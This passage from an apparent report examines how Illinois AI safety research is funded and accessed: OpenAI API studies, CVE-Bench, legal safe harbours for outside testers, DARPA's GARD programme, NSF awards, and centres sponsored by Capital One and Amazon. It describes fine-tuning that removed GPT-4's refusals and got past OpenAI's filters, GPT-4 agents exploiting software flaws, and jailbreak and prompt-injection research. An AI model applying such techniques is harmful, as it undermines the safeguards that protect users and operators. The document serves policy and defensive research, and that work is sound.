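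The group needed no such permission for its next study of OpenAI's models described here, published about five months later. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language model agents could exploit 15 known software flaws in isolated test systems. They accessed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API and calculated their costs from OpenAI's listed prices.

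The two studies found that further training could remove most of GPT-4's refusals, and that a GPT-4 agent could exploit most of the software flaws when given their descriptions, while nine other models exploited none.

Both teams told OpenAI what they had found. After the fine-tuning study, OpenAI added protections, and Zhan and colleagues repeated their method to test them. OpenAI now filtered out some harmful prompts, which made the method harder to use, but the researchers' training examples still got through. This is better evidence than the statement on Microsoft's website, because the researchers tested the fix themselves and reported that it was incomplete. Their special access evidently didn't stop them from publishing an unflattering result.

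Fang and colleagues report that they told OpenAI about their study of software flaws before publication, and that the company "explicitly requested" that they not release their prompts to the general public. They agreed and now supply the prompts only on request. They also gave ethical reasons for withholding the prompts and noted that other cybersecurity work does the same, so they might have withheld them without being asked.

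Withholding the prompts makes the Illinois result harder for others to check unless the researchers agree to share them. The researchers faced a similar difficulty in the same paper when they compared their agent with another team's, which had apparently performed much worse. They suspected that the prompt was the main reason, but they couldn't be sure because the other team had not published the details of its agent.

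GPT-4 was the only model that succeeded at any of the tasks, so the group could hardly have done this research without access to OpenAI's models. Researchers in that position have a practical reason to cooperate with a request from the company, whatever they think of it. OpenAI's request was not an order, though, and nothing in the paper suggests that the company made any threat.

In DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models and discussed the risk of misuse, but they published their prompts, including some that got around the models' restrictions. They planned to keep only newly generated prompts private, so that nobody could train a model specifically to pass the test. The difference may come from the subject, since instructions for breaking into computers are more obviously dangerous than a prompt that makes a chatbot rude. OpenAI may also have treated the two groups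 differently.

These cases involve one developer, and they don't reveal the terms on which the groups of Singh, Zhang or Varshney use companies' models.

### CVE-Bench in OpenAI's system cards

A developer uses CVE-Bench, the work of an Illinois group. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known software flaws. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) selected 40 flaws in free, open-source web applications for *CVE-Bench*. All were published within about six weeks in May and June 2024 and had a severity score of at least 9 out of 10.

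For each flaw, the team set up an isolated copy of the application and reproduced a working attack to make sure that the task was possible, which took between 5 and 24 hours of work. The agent being tested tries to achieve any one of eight goals, such as reading a protected database or making the website unavailable, and a program checks whether it succeeds. In the "one-day" version of the test, the agent receives a short public description of the flaw, while in the "zero-day" version it has to find the flaw on its own. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on up to 25% of the one-day tasks and 13% of the zero-day tasks.

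Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has limits. It counts only attacks that achieve one of the eight goals, so an agent could do real damage and still get no credit. Its 40 web applications, all from one short period, are also a narrow sample of the world's software.

Twelve of the 16 authors list Illinois as their affiliation and the other four list no institution, so no developer had a declared part in writing the paper. The acknowledgements credit the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, with unspecified contributions to the benchmark's development. This is a direct link between Kang's group and the institute, separate from the membership of Varshney's group in the institute's consortium.

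OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant assesses the model's cybersecurity abilities in sections on CVE-Bench, "capture the flag" exercises (hacking puzzles) and a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The card supports part of the claim in Kang's MATS biography that leading laboratories and governments use his group's benchmarks. The claim remains unconfirmed for InjecAgent, the group's other well-known benchmark, and for laboratories other than OpenAI.

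OpenAI seems to have been using CVE-Bench for some time. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper about cybersecurity agents that improve their methods as they work, lists a 90% score from OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. If that figure is right, OpenAI's models went from failing most of the tasks to completing nearly all of them in less than a year.

The comparison is loose, though. *CyberEvolver* also mentions an evaluation, probably OpenAI's, that used only 34 of the 40 tasks. The 90% score comes from version 1.0 of the benchmark, and a later audit found problems with how that version measured success. Version 2.0 included fixes for these problems, and version 2.1 changed one of the criteria again. Some of the improvement could therefore come from weaknesses in the test, although they are unlikely to account for most of it.

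Kang's group put the code and data for CVE-Bench online, so OpenAI could use it without a partnership. That use creates no obligation on either side, but it gives the Illinois researchers some influence, because their decision to focus on severe flaws in web applications now affects what OpenAI publishes about its models' abilities.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers who test a model without the developer's permission may break the developer's terms of service. Developers write these terms to deter criminals, but the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others also prohibited much ordinary safety research in early 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues. A jailbreak, for instance, breaks the terms even if its writer only wants to report it.

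The most likely penalty is a suspended account. Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, an image-generation company, had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but kept most details private to protect the researchers. They described one case in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system copied existing images. Midjourney gave no warning or refunds, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. For a university group, losing an account could also stop other projects that use the same model.

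Lawsuits are less likely but more serious. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access to a computer without authorisation, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits getting around technical protections. It is uncertain how either law applies to misleading a language model with text, and this can itself deter researchers.

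In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for developers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows the company's policy for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend or otherwise penalise researchers' accounts for such research.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covered, avoid harming users or looking at private data, and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. OpenAI's request to Kang's group went further, since Fang and colleagues mention no date after which they could release their prompts.

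Under the proposal, protection would depend on what people did, not on whether they called themselves researchers. Anyone who wanted protection would have to be able to show afterwards that they had followed the rules, so criminals would gain nothing by claiming to be researchers. The authors also insisted that companies should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had under their existing policies. A company's promise could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so the authors recommended that governments deal with that separately.

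Protecting accounts is harder because a company must decide whether to suspend someone long before a court considers the evidence. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could at least offer a transparent appeal. They admitted that the first option would fail if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics. They also proposed that the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which Varshney's group had joined the month before, could encourage companies to adopt safe harbours.

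They reported that fear of penalties leads some researchers to study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones, or text instead of images. Much of the research concentrates on a few models. Llama 2 is popular because researchers can download and test it without risking an account, and OpenAI's models are popular because they are capable, widely used and available through an API. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's access programmes.

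These observations come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and include no numbers. The authors accept that the sample is skewed towards people who went ahead with safety research despite the risks. This may have led them to underestimate how many others were put off. But people campaigning for legal protection also have a reason to emphasise the harm done by its absence.

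Kang is one of the proposal's 23 authors and the only one who lists Illinois as an affiliation. *Position* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the version published in the proceedings of a major machine learning conference, also names him. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation. It is unconfirmed whether Kang or anyone else from Illinois signed it.

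The fine-tuning study by Kang's group doesn't fit clearly into either of the proposal's categories, independent or invited research. Longpre and colleagues cite it as an example of what outside testers can discover after a model's release, but the group did the study in collaboration with OpenAI, using a service that most outsiders could not get. Kang's co-authorship of the proposal suggests that a researcher can have a good working relationship with a company and still want protection that doesn't depend on that relationship.

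A draft of the proposal prompted OpenAI to extend its safe harbour from conventional security research to "academic research related to model safety", though the authors thought the limits of this protection were still unclear. Other companies' safe harbours covered only conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

Progress after that was slow. In a policy brief from July 2024 or later, Stanford HAI found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. It is unclear whether any of them has offered it since, so an Illinois researcher who plans to test a closed model in late 2026 should check the developer's current terms first.

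## Award records: what the National Science Foundation and DARPA paid for

DecodingTrust received part of its funding from NSF, DARPA and NASA. DARPA's share came through Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme whose published rules included numerical targets. Readers can therefore compare what the agency wanted with what one Illinois group did.

### What DARPA wanted from GARD

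DARPA opened GARD to proposals in February 2019. The programme addressed deception attacks, in which someone manipulates the inputs of a machine learning system to make it behave wrongly. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car's software that mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. *NSF CAREER Award Positions Bo Li to Provide a More Secure Framework* (Seidlitz, 2021) credits Li with showing that printed stickers can cause the same kind of mistake in a car's camera system. Both accounts probably refer to the same experiment, in which case DARPA used Li's earlier research to justify the programme that later funded her.

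DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes a 48-month programme with a 12-month phase followed by two 18-month phases. DARPA told applicants to budget for a start on 1 December 2019, which would put the end in late November 2023. The programme's page, DARPA's *GARD*, gives no dates, so the actual end may have been later.

DARPA wanted a theory of what makes learned systems easy or hard to deceive, defences based on that theory, and a testbed for comparing them. It would not fund work that only defended against specific attacks, because attackers kept finding ways around each new defence. In its call for proposals, DARPA discussed adversarial training, one of the more promising defences of the time, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs. This can protect against any attack that changes an input by less than a set amount,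 but an attacker who makes a different kind of change can still deceive the model. Proofs from neural network verifiers have much the same limit.

The call's threat models differ first in what the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker has the whole model, including its parameters. A "black-box" attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, like a customer using an API. A "blind" attacker can do neither, and has to develop the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target.

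Attackers can corrupt a model's training data, which researchers call poisoning, or alter its inputs after training. These alterations may be digital or physical, such as a sticker on a road sign. DARPA considered physical attacks especially important because they get past any defence that protects only inputs already inside the system.

DARPA required every GARD team developing practical defences to protect both systems that process still images and systems that process audio or video. Text was optional. The programme excluded privacy and data theft, ordinary random noise, conventional cybersecurity and attacks on military systems. Although the Department of Defense funded GARD, DARPA called it basic research and promised that its test scenarios would not imitate any particular military system.

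### How DARPA planned to score a defence

The call defines two main scores, which compare four measurements of a system's accuracy. Let $N$ be the accuracy with no attack and no defence, $P$ the accuracy under attack with no defence, $B$ the accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and $M$ the accuracy under attack with the new defence. The scores are

$$\mathrm{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

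The first, the "defense figure of merit", is the share of lost accuracy that the new defence recovers, so a perfect defence scores 1. The second, "defense improvement over baseline defense", compares that recovery with the existing defence's, so a score above 1 is an improvement.

For example, an attack might reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 90% to 10%, and an existing defence might raise it back to 34%. A new defence that raises it to 74% would recover 64 of the 80 lost percentage points, for a DFOM of 0.8. The existing defence recovers 24 points, so the new one's DIBD would be 64/24, or about 2.7. These scores would meet DARPA's targets for the second phase but not the third, which would require accuracy above 86%.

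| Type of input | Phase 1: DFOM, DIBD | Phase 2: DFOM, DIBD | Phase 3: DFOM, DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | above 0.3, above 1.3 | above 0.7, above 2 | above 0.95, above 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3, above 1.3 | above 0.7, above 10 | above 0.95, above 100 |
| Video | above 0.3, above 1.3 | above 0.7, above 10 | above 0.95, above 100 |

The final targets for sound and video require a DIBD above 100. Unless a defended system becomes more accurate than the original was without any attack, it can meet them only if the existing defence recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy, however well the new defence works. So DARPA evidently expected existing defences for sound and video to be almost useless.

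DARPA knew that such scores could mislead. In its call, it warned that researchers could game one simpler measure, the gap between $N$ and $M$, by testing a weak defence against a weak attack. It also listed other things to measure, including computing power and energy use, since a defence might meet its target and still need too many resources to be practical.

To keep the tests objective, DARPA did not let the same organisation build both the defences and the testbed. It separately selected a government evaluator to devise the scenarios. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world. The evaluator could combine factors, for instance by testing a defence against a physical attack while limiting the defender's computing power. Teams would attend reviews twice a year.

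By December 2021 the testbed, Armory, was public. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research had built it and several related tools, according to DARPA (2021). Armory runs a defence against known attacks and lets the user change the scenario to see whether the defence still works. It relies on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that predates GARD. Another tool, APRICOT, is a dataset for studying physical patches that cause object detectors to make errors.

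Google contributed defences already known to fail so that researchers could practise finding the faults. DARPA explained that people often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, then discovered that a small variation defeated it.

The institutions that DARPA credits with these tools include the University of Chicago but not Illinois. Li was still at Illinois in 2021, so Chicago's part in the testbed is not evidence that she contributed to it.

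### Li's part in GARD

In June 2023, Seidlitz reported that Li had earned $1 million to align her lab with GARD, but did not say when. If the programme was on schedule, it was then in month 43 of 48, so Li had either joined late or already held the money for some time. Her share was probably one of the smaller ones, since Intel, which led a GARD team with Georgia Tech, described their joint effort as lasting four years and costing several million dollars.

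Seidlitz writes that the project had a red team that presented a vulnerability and a blue team that tried to defend against it. This doesn't quite match the 2019 call, which limited the teams building defences to published attacks and made inventing new ones out of scope. The organisation that ran the testbed supplied the attacks and added new ones as they appeared in the literature. DARPA may have changed the arrangement after 2019, or Seidlitz may have used "red team" and "blue team" as familiar terms for testers and defenders. It is unclear which side Li's lab was on.

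GARD funded both theory and practical defences, and Li's lab may have belonged to the theoretical part. That would help explain why she said the project let her students work "without the pressure of a leaderboard", even though the programme had numerical targets. DARPA expected the theory teams mainly to publish papers and to make measurable progress on at least one of several goals, such as identifying what makes a system vulnerable. Li wanted to define the threat model more precisely, and the organisers didn't expect anyone to solve the vulnerability before the project ended.

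DecodingTrust is the clearest example of an Illinois paper that credits GARD, and its robustness tests fit the programme well. Wang and colleagues carried misleading text over from open models to OpenAI's, which is how DARPA's "blind" attacker works. In its call, DARPA described this kind of attack as important for the future and rarely studied. Unlike a truly blind attacker, however, the researchers could also query GPT-4 to measure the result.

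Other parts of the paper are outside GARD's scope. For example, DecodingTrust tests whether the GPT models leak private information, but GARD excluded privacy. That isn't necessarily a breach of the rules, because GARD was one of many funders and the acknowledgements don't specify which work each one funded. The DARPA money might have paid only for the robustness tests.

### Li's NSF award for early-career faculty

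On 3 June 2021, NSF began a five-year, $500,000 grant to Li through CAREER, its program for early-career faculty. According to Seidlitz, Li planned to use the money to add two doctoral students to her team and buy computing resources.

Li observed that people are harder to fool than models. A driver who sees a stop sign with stickers on it still recognizes it, partly because of its shape and position. She proposed to give models some of this outside knowledge and to prove how much more robust it made them.

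The award had three aims. The first was to extract useful information automatically from models and datasets and use it to make the models more robust. The second was to build a complete system that combined learning with human knowledge and could explain its predictions. The third was to demonstrate improved security, with guarantees, in real applications such as autonomous driving.

Two years later, Seidlitz described several results that closely match these plans. The group had proposed a framework called "Learning-Reasoning", which added human reasoning to a model to reduce the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and two students, Jiawei Zhang and Mintong Kang, had built a version that worked at larger scale. Another student, Linyi Li, had made a toolbox for certifying that neural networks are robust, and others had generated dangerous driving scenarios for testing autonomous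 vehicles. Seidlitz doesn't credit the CAREER award with these results, but the match suggests that Li largely carried out the programme she had proposed.

Singh and Zhang have also won NSF early-career awards, in 2023 and 2026.

### The ACTION institute

ACTION, the institute on AI and cybersecurity to which Li belongs, is much larger, with $20 million in funding over five years, according to UC Tech News. NSF made the award to the University of California, Santa Barbara, where the computer scientist Giovanni Vigna leads the institute. Government Technology's *Universities to Train AI to Outmaneuver Cyber Threats* lists ten partner institutions, including the University of Illinois, the University of Illinois Chicago and the University of Chicago, which are separate universities.

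The ACTION Institute acknowledges support from the Department of Homeland Security and IBM as well as NSF, so Li's tie to the institute is also an indirect tie to both of those funders. The page *AI Institute for Agent-Based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation* on HigherGov, a site that compiles federal spending data, shows $1 million from an NSF account for donations, which may well be IBM's contribution.

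The institute wants to build AI agents that help people defend computer networks. The agents would find and fix vulnerabilities, detect attacks, identify the attackers and help the network recover. They would learn continuously, share a knowledge bank, cooperate with each other and with human experts, and plan for an attacker's possible next moves. Li told Seidlitz that she hoped for systems with formal security guarantees that would hold even against unforeseen attacks.

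GARD was meant to protect AI systems from attackers, whereas ACTION mainly uses AI to protect other systems. The awards therefore paid for different research, though the subjects overlap because a security agent is of little use if an attacker can deceive it.

The award took the form of a cooperative agreement. Illinois's share of the money is unconfirmed.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

Illinois teams also won two awards under a programme on AI safety that NSF ran with the grant-makers Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered up to $1.5 million per project, with total spending expected to be about $10 million a year for two years. Employees of the two outside funders could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

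NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million. The average is only a rough guide to what Illinois received, because the projects could differ in size and Illinois shared both of its projects with another university.

Naira Hovakimyan, a professor of mechanical science and engineering at Illinois, leads the first project, "Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning across Autonomy Architectures". She works with Shenlong Wang of Illinois and Xiaofeng Wang of the University of South Carolina, according to Tucker, who described the project for Illinois. In control engineering, a "tube" is a region around a planned path that the vehicle should stay inside.

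The team is developing a system that keeps a vehicle safe by switching between two kinds of controller. One uses machine learning and performs better in most conditions, while the other is simpler and comes with stronger assurances. Switching safely depends on knowing how far to trust the vehicle's sensor data, which is Shenlong Wang's part of the research. The team hoped to test the method on electric cars and quadrotor drones by the third year.

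The second project, a collaboration with UCLA, concerns AI systems that produce output step by step, such as language models, which write one word at a time. The researchers planned to develop algorithms to assess whether such a system is safe in different situations and to enforce limits on what it does. This is close to Zhang's research on verification, but NSF names only the universities in its announcement, so it doesn't confirm that he is involved.

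### Other NSF awards at Illinois

Several other Illinois researchers hold or have held NSF awards for related work. Venugopal Veeravalli leads a project with two other universities on systems whose data change with time and place. Veeravalli, Atia and Zou list healthcare and transport among the intended uses in *Emerging Directions in Robust Learning and Inference*. This problem differs from GARD's because a patient population, for example, can change without anyone trying to deceive the model.

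An earlier Illinois award supported methods for checking drones and self-driving cars when their sensors are noisy, their computers are out of sync and their software takes shortcuts to reach a decision. CPS-VO's *Probabilistic Programming and Statistical Verification for Safe Autonomy* lists the award's dates as July 2020 to June 2024.

Han Zhao, an assistant professor of computer science, won two NSF awards in 2025. One is a $600,000 CAREER award for improving models by post-processing, which generally means adjusting a model's outputs after training instead of retraining it. His work includes fairness between groups of people, according to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *CS professor Han Zhao wins two NSF awards*.

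| Award | Illinois researcher | NSF number | Amount | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification for safe autonomy | — | 2008883 | — | July 2020 to June 2024 | CPS-VO |
| CAREER award on robust learning with outside knowledge | Bo Li | Probably 2046726 | $500,000 | Five years from June 2021 | Seidlitz |
| Emerging directions in robust learning | Venugopal Veeravalli | 2106727 | — | — | Veeravalli and colleagues |
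| ACTION institute, awarded to UC Santa Barbara | Bo Li, among others | 2229876 | $8.3 million committed by August 2024 | June 2023 to May 2028 | HigherGov |
| Guaranteed tubes for safe learning | Naira Hovakimyan and Shenlong Wang | — | — | — | Tucker |
| Safety constraints in sequential generation, with UCLA | — | — | — | — | NSF |
| CAREER award on post-processing | Han Zhao | — | $600,000 | To July 2030 | Siebel School of Computing and Data Science |

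The number for Li's CAREER award, 2046726, is an inference. DecodingTrust acknowledges an award with that number, and the number's first digits fit a proposal from the year before her CAREER award began.

### Who chooses the question

Under CAREER, applicants propose their own subject. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was narrower. NSF required the research to be about safety, but applicants chose which system to study, how to define "safe" for it and how to establish that it was safe. NSF suggested examples from healthcare, criminal justice, transport and finance but did not limit applicants to these. A proposal had to define safety in plain English, explain the assumptions behind that definition and include a plan for testing the result.

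GARD applicants had much less freedom to define the problem. DARPA had chosen the kinds of attack, the main types of data, the scores and the targets, and its evaluator would choose the test scenarios. Teams still chose their own methods, and could choose between theory and practical defences, between audio and video, and between poisoning and attacks on a finished model. DARPA also invited them to discuss possible scenarios.

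After the award, DARPA wanted technical reports every quarter, financial reports every month, a monthly call with the programme manager, and the source code. It also divided the programme into phases with separate targets. NSF's safety programme held an annual meeting for the researchers it funded. A team that found a more interesting problem halfway through could probably have changed direction more easily under NSF, though its grant would still have tied it broadly to its proposal.

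NSF's safety programme was restrictive too. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so the kind of work GARD funded would have been ineligible. GARD excluded robustness to random noise, which could have suited NSF's programme. A researcher whose method handled both adversaries and noise could have applied to either agency, but would have had to present it to DARPA as a defence against attackers and to NSF as protection against accidents.

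### Grants older than the research they supported

DecodingTrust shows how loosely a paper can be related to the proposals that paid for it. It acknowledges three NSF awards, GARD, a NASA grant, a Sloan fellowship, and money from Amazon and eBay. Koyejo separately acknowledges three more NSF awards, the National Institutes of Health, an agricultural research agency, the Sloan Foundation and Google.

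NSF award numbers normally begin with the last two digits of the fiscal year in which the agency received the proposal. DecodingTrust lists six NSF award numbers, which begin with 19, 20 or 22. The latest of these fiscal years ended on 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the applicants could not have written any of the six proposals to test ChatGPT or the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the paper examines. DARPA published its call for GARD even earlier, in February 2019, when language models were much less capable, and the program focused mainly on images.

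The award dates make it very unlikely that NSF or DARPA commissioned an evaluation of OpenAI's models, though a reader who saw both agencies in the acknowledgements might assume they had. Using the grants for this work was not improper. Research grants often pay for students and computers over several years, and researchers can pursue a general aim with a system that didn't exist when they applied. Li's CAREER proposal was about making machine learning robust, which can reasonably be tested on a language model.

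The ACTION award could hardly have paid for most of the work in the first version of DecodingTrust. Its funding began on 1 June 2023, after OpenAI had released the models, and the paper first came out later that month. The award may have supported later additions, such as the comparison with Llama 2, which Meta released in July. The paper may also list the award because one of its authors had recently joined the ACTION institute.

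### The awards in 2025 and 2026

It is unconfirmed whether NSF terminated, reduced or delayed any of these awards in 2025 or 2026. Cuts in those years would have come too late to affect GARD, which should have finished in late 2023, or the award for verifying autonomous systems, which ended in June 2024.

ACTION had more funding at risk. By August 2024, about a quarter of the way through its five years, the government had committed $8.3 million, or about 41% of the $20 million announced, according to HigherGov. The remaining $11.7 million depended on later decisions, so a cut could shrink the institute without NSF formally cancelling it. Any reduction would probably affect the partner universities as well as Santa Barbara.

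NSF planned to support the safety projects with standard grants, which it normally funds in full at the start. A later budget cut would therefore put the projects at less risk, but NSF could still terminate a grant before the researchers had spent the money.

Li's CAREER funding was due to end in June 2026, the month she joined Meta. NSF often gives researchers extra time to spend remaining funds, so the award may have continued a little longer. Her departure could also affect ACTION, regardless of the federal budget. NSF makes its awards to universities, and when a lead researcher leaves, the university usually has to ask NSF to approve a replacement or a transfer.

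NSF was still making new awards for trustworthy machine learning at Illinois in August 2025. Zhao said he was thrilled to hear about his two awards, "especially during these challenging times". The CAREER award is due to support his research until July 2030.

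## Company awards, sponsored centres and foundation grants

Besides her federal grants, Bo Li has won research awards from seven companies, which Seidlitz listed in June 2023 as Amazon, Meta, Google, Intel, Microsoft Research, eBay and IBM. The Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's list of her honours ends in 2022 and doesn't include eBay or Microsoft, so those two awards may have come later. Intel's 2020 "Rising Star" award seems more like a prize for promising faculty than payment for a project.

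### What Amazon and Facebook funded

Li's 2020 Amazon award had produced four papers by early 2022, according to *Finding — and preventing — vulnerabilities in machine learning models*, an article on Amazon's research website. In one, Li and her co-authors showed how someone using an online service could uncover private connections between people, such as links in a social network, from the data behind the service's model. Amazon sells online machine learning services, so it had funded research that exposed a weakness in its own kind of product. The other papers were about protection, including one that described a way to generate artificial data from sensitive records without exposing the people in them.

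Amazon may also have seen a commercial use for the work. The titles of Li's 2019 and 2020 awards, as listed by Amazon Science, describe trustworthy machine learning or its evaluation as a "service", which is how Amazon sells cloud computing. Li was interested in having her methods added to the tools of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, and she joined it as a visiting academic in early 2022 while still an assistant professor at Illinois. The amounts of the awards are unconfirmed.

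Li shared her 2021 Facebook award with Han Zhao, the Illinois computer scientist who later won two NSF awards. They proposed to make federated learning, which trains one model on data that stay on many separate devices or servers, "certifiably private, robust, and explainable". Facebook's call for proposals was about statistics, and its topics included privacy-aware analysis of noisy data held in many places. Facebook chose 10 winners from 134 proposals, according to its *Announcing the winners of the 2021 statistics for improving insights* (2021). With that many proposals, a company can choose research that suits it without asking anyone to change a proposal.

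The amount and terms of Li and Zhao's Facebook award are unconfirmed. Facebook offered up to $100,000 per award in a different call, on monitoring machine learning systems for threats, as an unrestricted gift to the researcher's university. If Li and Zhao's award took the same form, Facebook had no claim on their results. The subjects and terms of Li's awards from Google, eBay, Microsoft and IBM are also unconfirmed.

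### Capital One's centre for AI safety and security

In June 2025, Capital One and the university launched the Center for Generative AI Safety, Knowledge Systems, and Cybersecurity (ASKS). The bank pledged $3 million over five years for faculty projects and doctoral fellowships (Adams, 2025, *Capital One and University of Illinois Launch ASKS Center*). That averages $600,000 a year, slightly more than the five-year total of Li's NSF early-career award.

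ASKS's *Call for Proposals 2026-2027* limits each project to $75,000 for a year, enough for one doctoral student and two weeks of the professor's summer salary. Capital One's scientists help supervise the student.

Capital One can influence a project before anyone formally judges it. Applicants may first send a one-page abstract to the bank's scientists, who consider whether the bank would like to work with the researcher and whether the project fits "industry goals", then say whether they encourage a full proposal. This step is optional, but few applicants are likely to turn down advice from the sponsor. The full proposal must not mention Capital One or speculate about how the bank might use the research. This rule keeps the proposal focused on science, but by then the bank has had a chance to explain what interests it.

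A joint board of the centre's leaders and Capital One scientists makes the final choice. For the first year it chose six projects, and three of them went to members of the centre's leadership, namely Li, the director Heng Ji and the associate director Gang Wang. Board members who apply can't judge that round, which deals with the conflict of interest but left at most three of the six Illinois professors in the leadership to judge alongside the bank's scientists.

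Capital One (2025) and a second announcement from Capital One in July 2026 include projects by four of the groups described earlier:

| Academic year | Researchers | Project | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Bo Li | SentinelAgent | A security agent that generates attacks on AI agents, detects risks and applies guardrails based on policies |
| 2025–26 | Daniel Kang | CVE-Bench++ | A harder version of CVE-Bench, with recent and more complex software flaws |
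| 2025–26 | Gang Wang and Huan Zhang | LLM reasoning for code safety | Tests of whether the reasoning a model gives for its code is faithful, and ways to improve it |
| 2026–27 | Sasa Misailovic and Gagandeep Singh | SafeAgency | Mathematical proofs that an AI agent will stay within set limits |

The projects are close to these researchers' existing work, so Capital One seems to have picked people whose work it wanted more of. Kang's team aimed to have its new benchmark ready by August 2026, but whether it met that date is unconfirmed.

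Li's project also fits the call closely. ASKS's *Call for Proposals 2025-2026* included guardrails, jailbreaking and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, among its topics. The board was to consider scientific merit and "potential technology transfer activities", but the centre left technology transfer out of the next year's criteria. The funding period ran to the end of August 2026, so Li's project had about three months left when she joined Meta.

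SentinelAgent overlaps with the safety products of Virtue AI, which Li co-founded. She listed the company as an affiliation on AIR-Bench in 2024, but it is unconfirmed what conflicts of interest her more recent papers disclose.

### How a bank's interests differ from a developer's

Capital One's university centres study responsible AI and its uses in financial systems and services, according to the bank's *Partnering with the scientific community*. In its 2026 announcement, the bank gave practical reasons for most of the projects it was funding. It wanted language models that reason faithfully, so that it could trust them in financial applications, and models that understand how code runs, so that it could protect its core technology. It also wanted to know why AI agents fail during long tasks, because a small early error can grow into a serious one that affects customers.

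A developer such as OpenAI also has reason to care about all of these problems, but it has to sell the model. If an Illinois team finds that a commercial model leaks customers' details, the finding is bad publicity for the developer but useful to a bank deciding whether to buy. A bank can therefore be more comfortable sponsoring critical tests of other companies' models, though it would probably be less keen on a paper about weaknesses in its own systems.

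A bank also has less reason to pay for research on harm to people who are not its customers. Neither of the two ASKS calls mentions biological weapons or political manipulation, for example. Applicants could still propose such subjects, since the topic lists are not exhaustive, but they would have to persuade a board that includes the bank's scientists.

The difference shouldn't be exaggerated, because Capital One has its own AI research team and wants more capable systems as well as safer ones. Its calls for proposals include reasoning and synthetic data among their "safety" topics, though work on either could simply make a model more useful. One 2026–27 project is on AI agents that simulate several possible outcomes before they act, and the bank sees uses for it in product development.

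### The Amazon centre

Heng Ji directs both the Capital One centre and the Amazon-Illinois Center on AI for Interactive Conversational Experiences (AICE), which launched in 2023. She was also an Amazon Scholar, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon and UIUC announce inaugural slate of funded research projects*.

Two of the centre's first five projects, Singh's and Zhao's, were mainly about trustworthiness. Singh's fairness project was to use probabilistic methods, which he said would give more confidence than testing. Zhao proposed two measures of safety. The first requires a model to recognise when a question is unlike its training data and assign its answer low confidence, so that the answer can be held back. The second requires a model to be consistent, because if it gives contradictory answers in the same situation, at least one must be false.

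Amazon's money later went mostly to making models more capable. Bushman (2025) reported in *Grainger faculty awarded CSL AICE grants* that four faculty members received $475,000 for five projects, an average of $95,000 per project. The projects were about engineering assistants, information retrieval, agents that plan over long periods, long videos and 3D animation. None was primarily about safety. The centre's total budget is unconfirmed.

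AICE's *Call for Proposals 2025-2026* suggested eight areas in which Illinois researchers could seek Amazon funding, including model evaluation and responsible AI, which included automated red teaming and resistance to jailbreaks. The centre reserved its one or two larger awards for ambitious work in four other areas: better models, reasoning, agents and applications.

A joint board reviews proposals to Amazon's centre, as at the Capital One centre. Amazon can also apply its own criteria, and its award decisions are final. It may fund a project as a gift or as sponsored research, and funding for sponsored research also covers the university's overheads. Both centres ask applicants about their plans to release data or results openly, so the sponsors presumably expect at least some of the work to become public. It is unconfirmed who owns the results, or whether either company can review a paper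 before publication.

Amazon is much clearer about the proposals themselves. Its staff may copy, edit and share them within the company, and Amazon may later develop an identical idea without paying the applicant. Applicants must not include anything confidential. These terms protect Amazon from claims that it stole an idea it was already working on, but a researcher who describes a commercially valuable idea takes a risk. The terms twice mention a "USC Center", so Amazon probably reused them from a similar arrangement at the University of Southern California.

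### The IBM institute

The IBM-Illinois Discovery Accelerator Institute (IIDAI) is far larger and less focused on safety. In 2021 IBM, the university and the State of Illinois planned a $200 million, ten-year project that included a new building (AIwire, *IBM Joins Effort to Build $200M AI, Cloud, Quantum Discovery Accelerator*, 2021). They did not disclose how much each would pay. The institute has since received a five-year, $35 million renewal (Bushman, *Pioneering IBM, Illinois partnership extended through 2031*, 2026). The two totals are hard to compare because the first covered a building and had several contributors.

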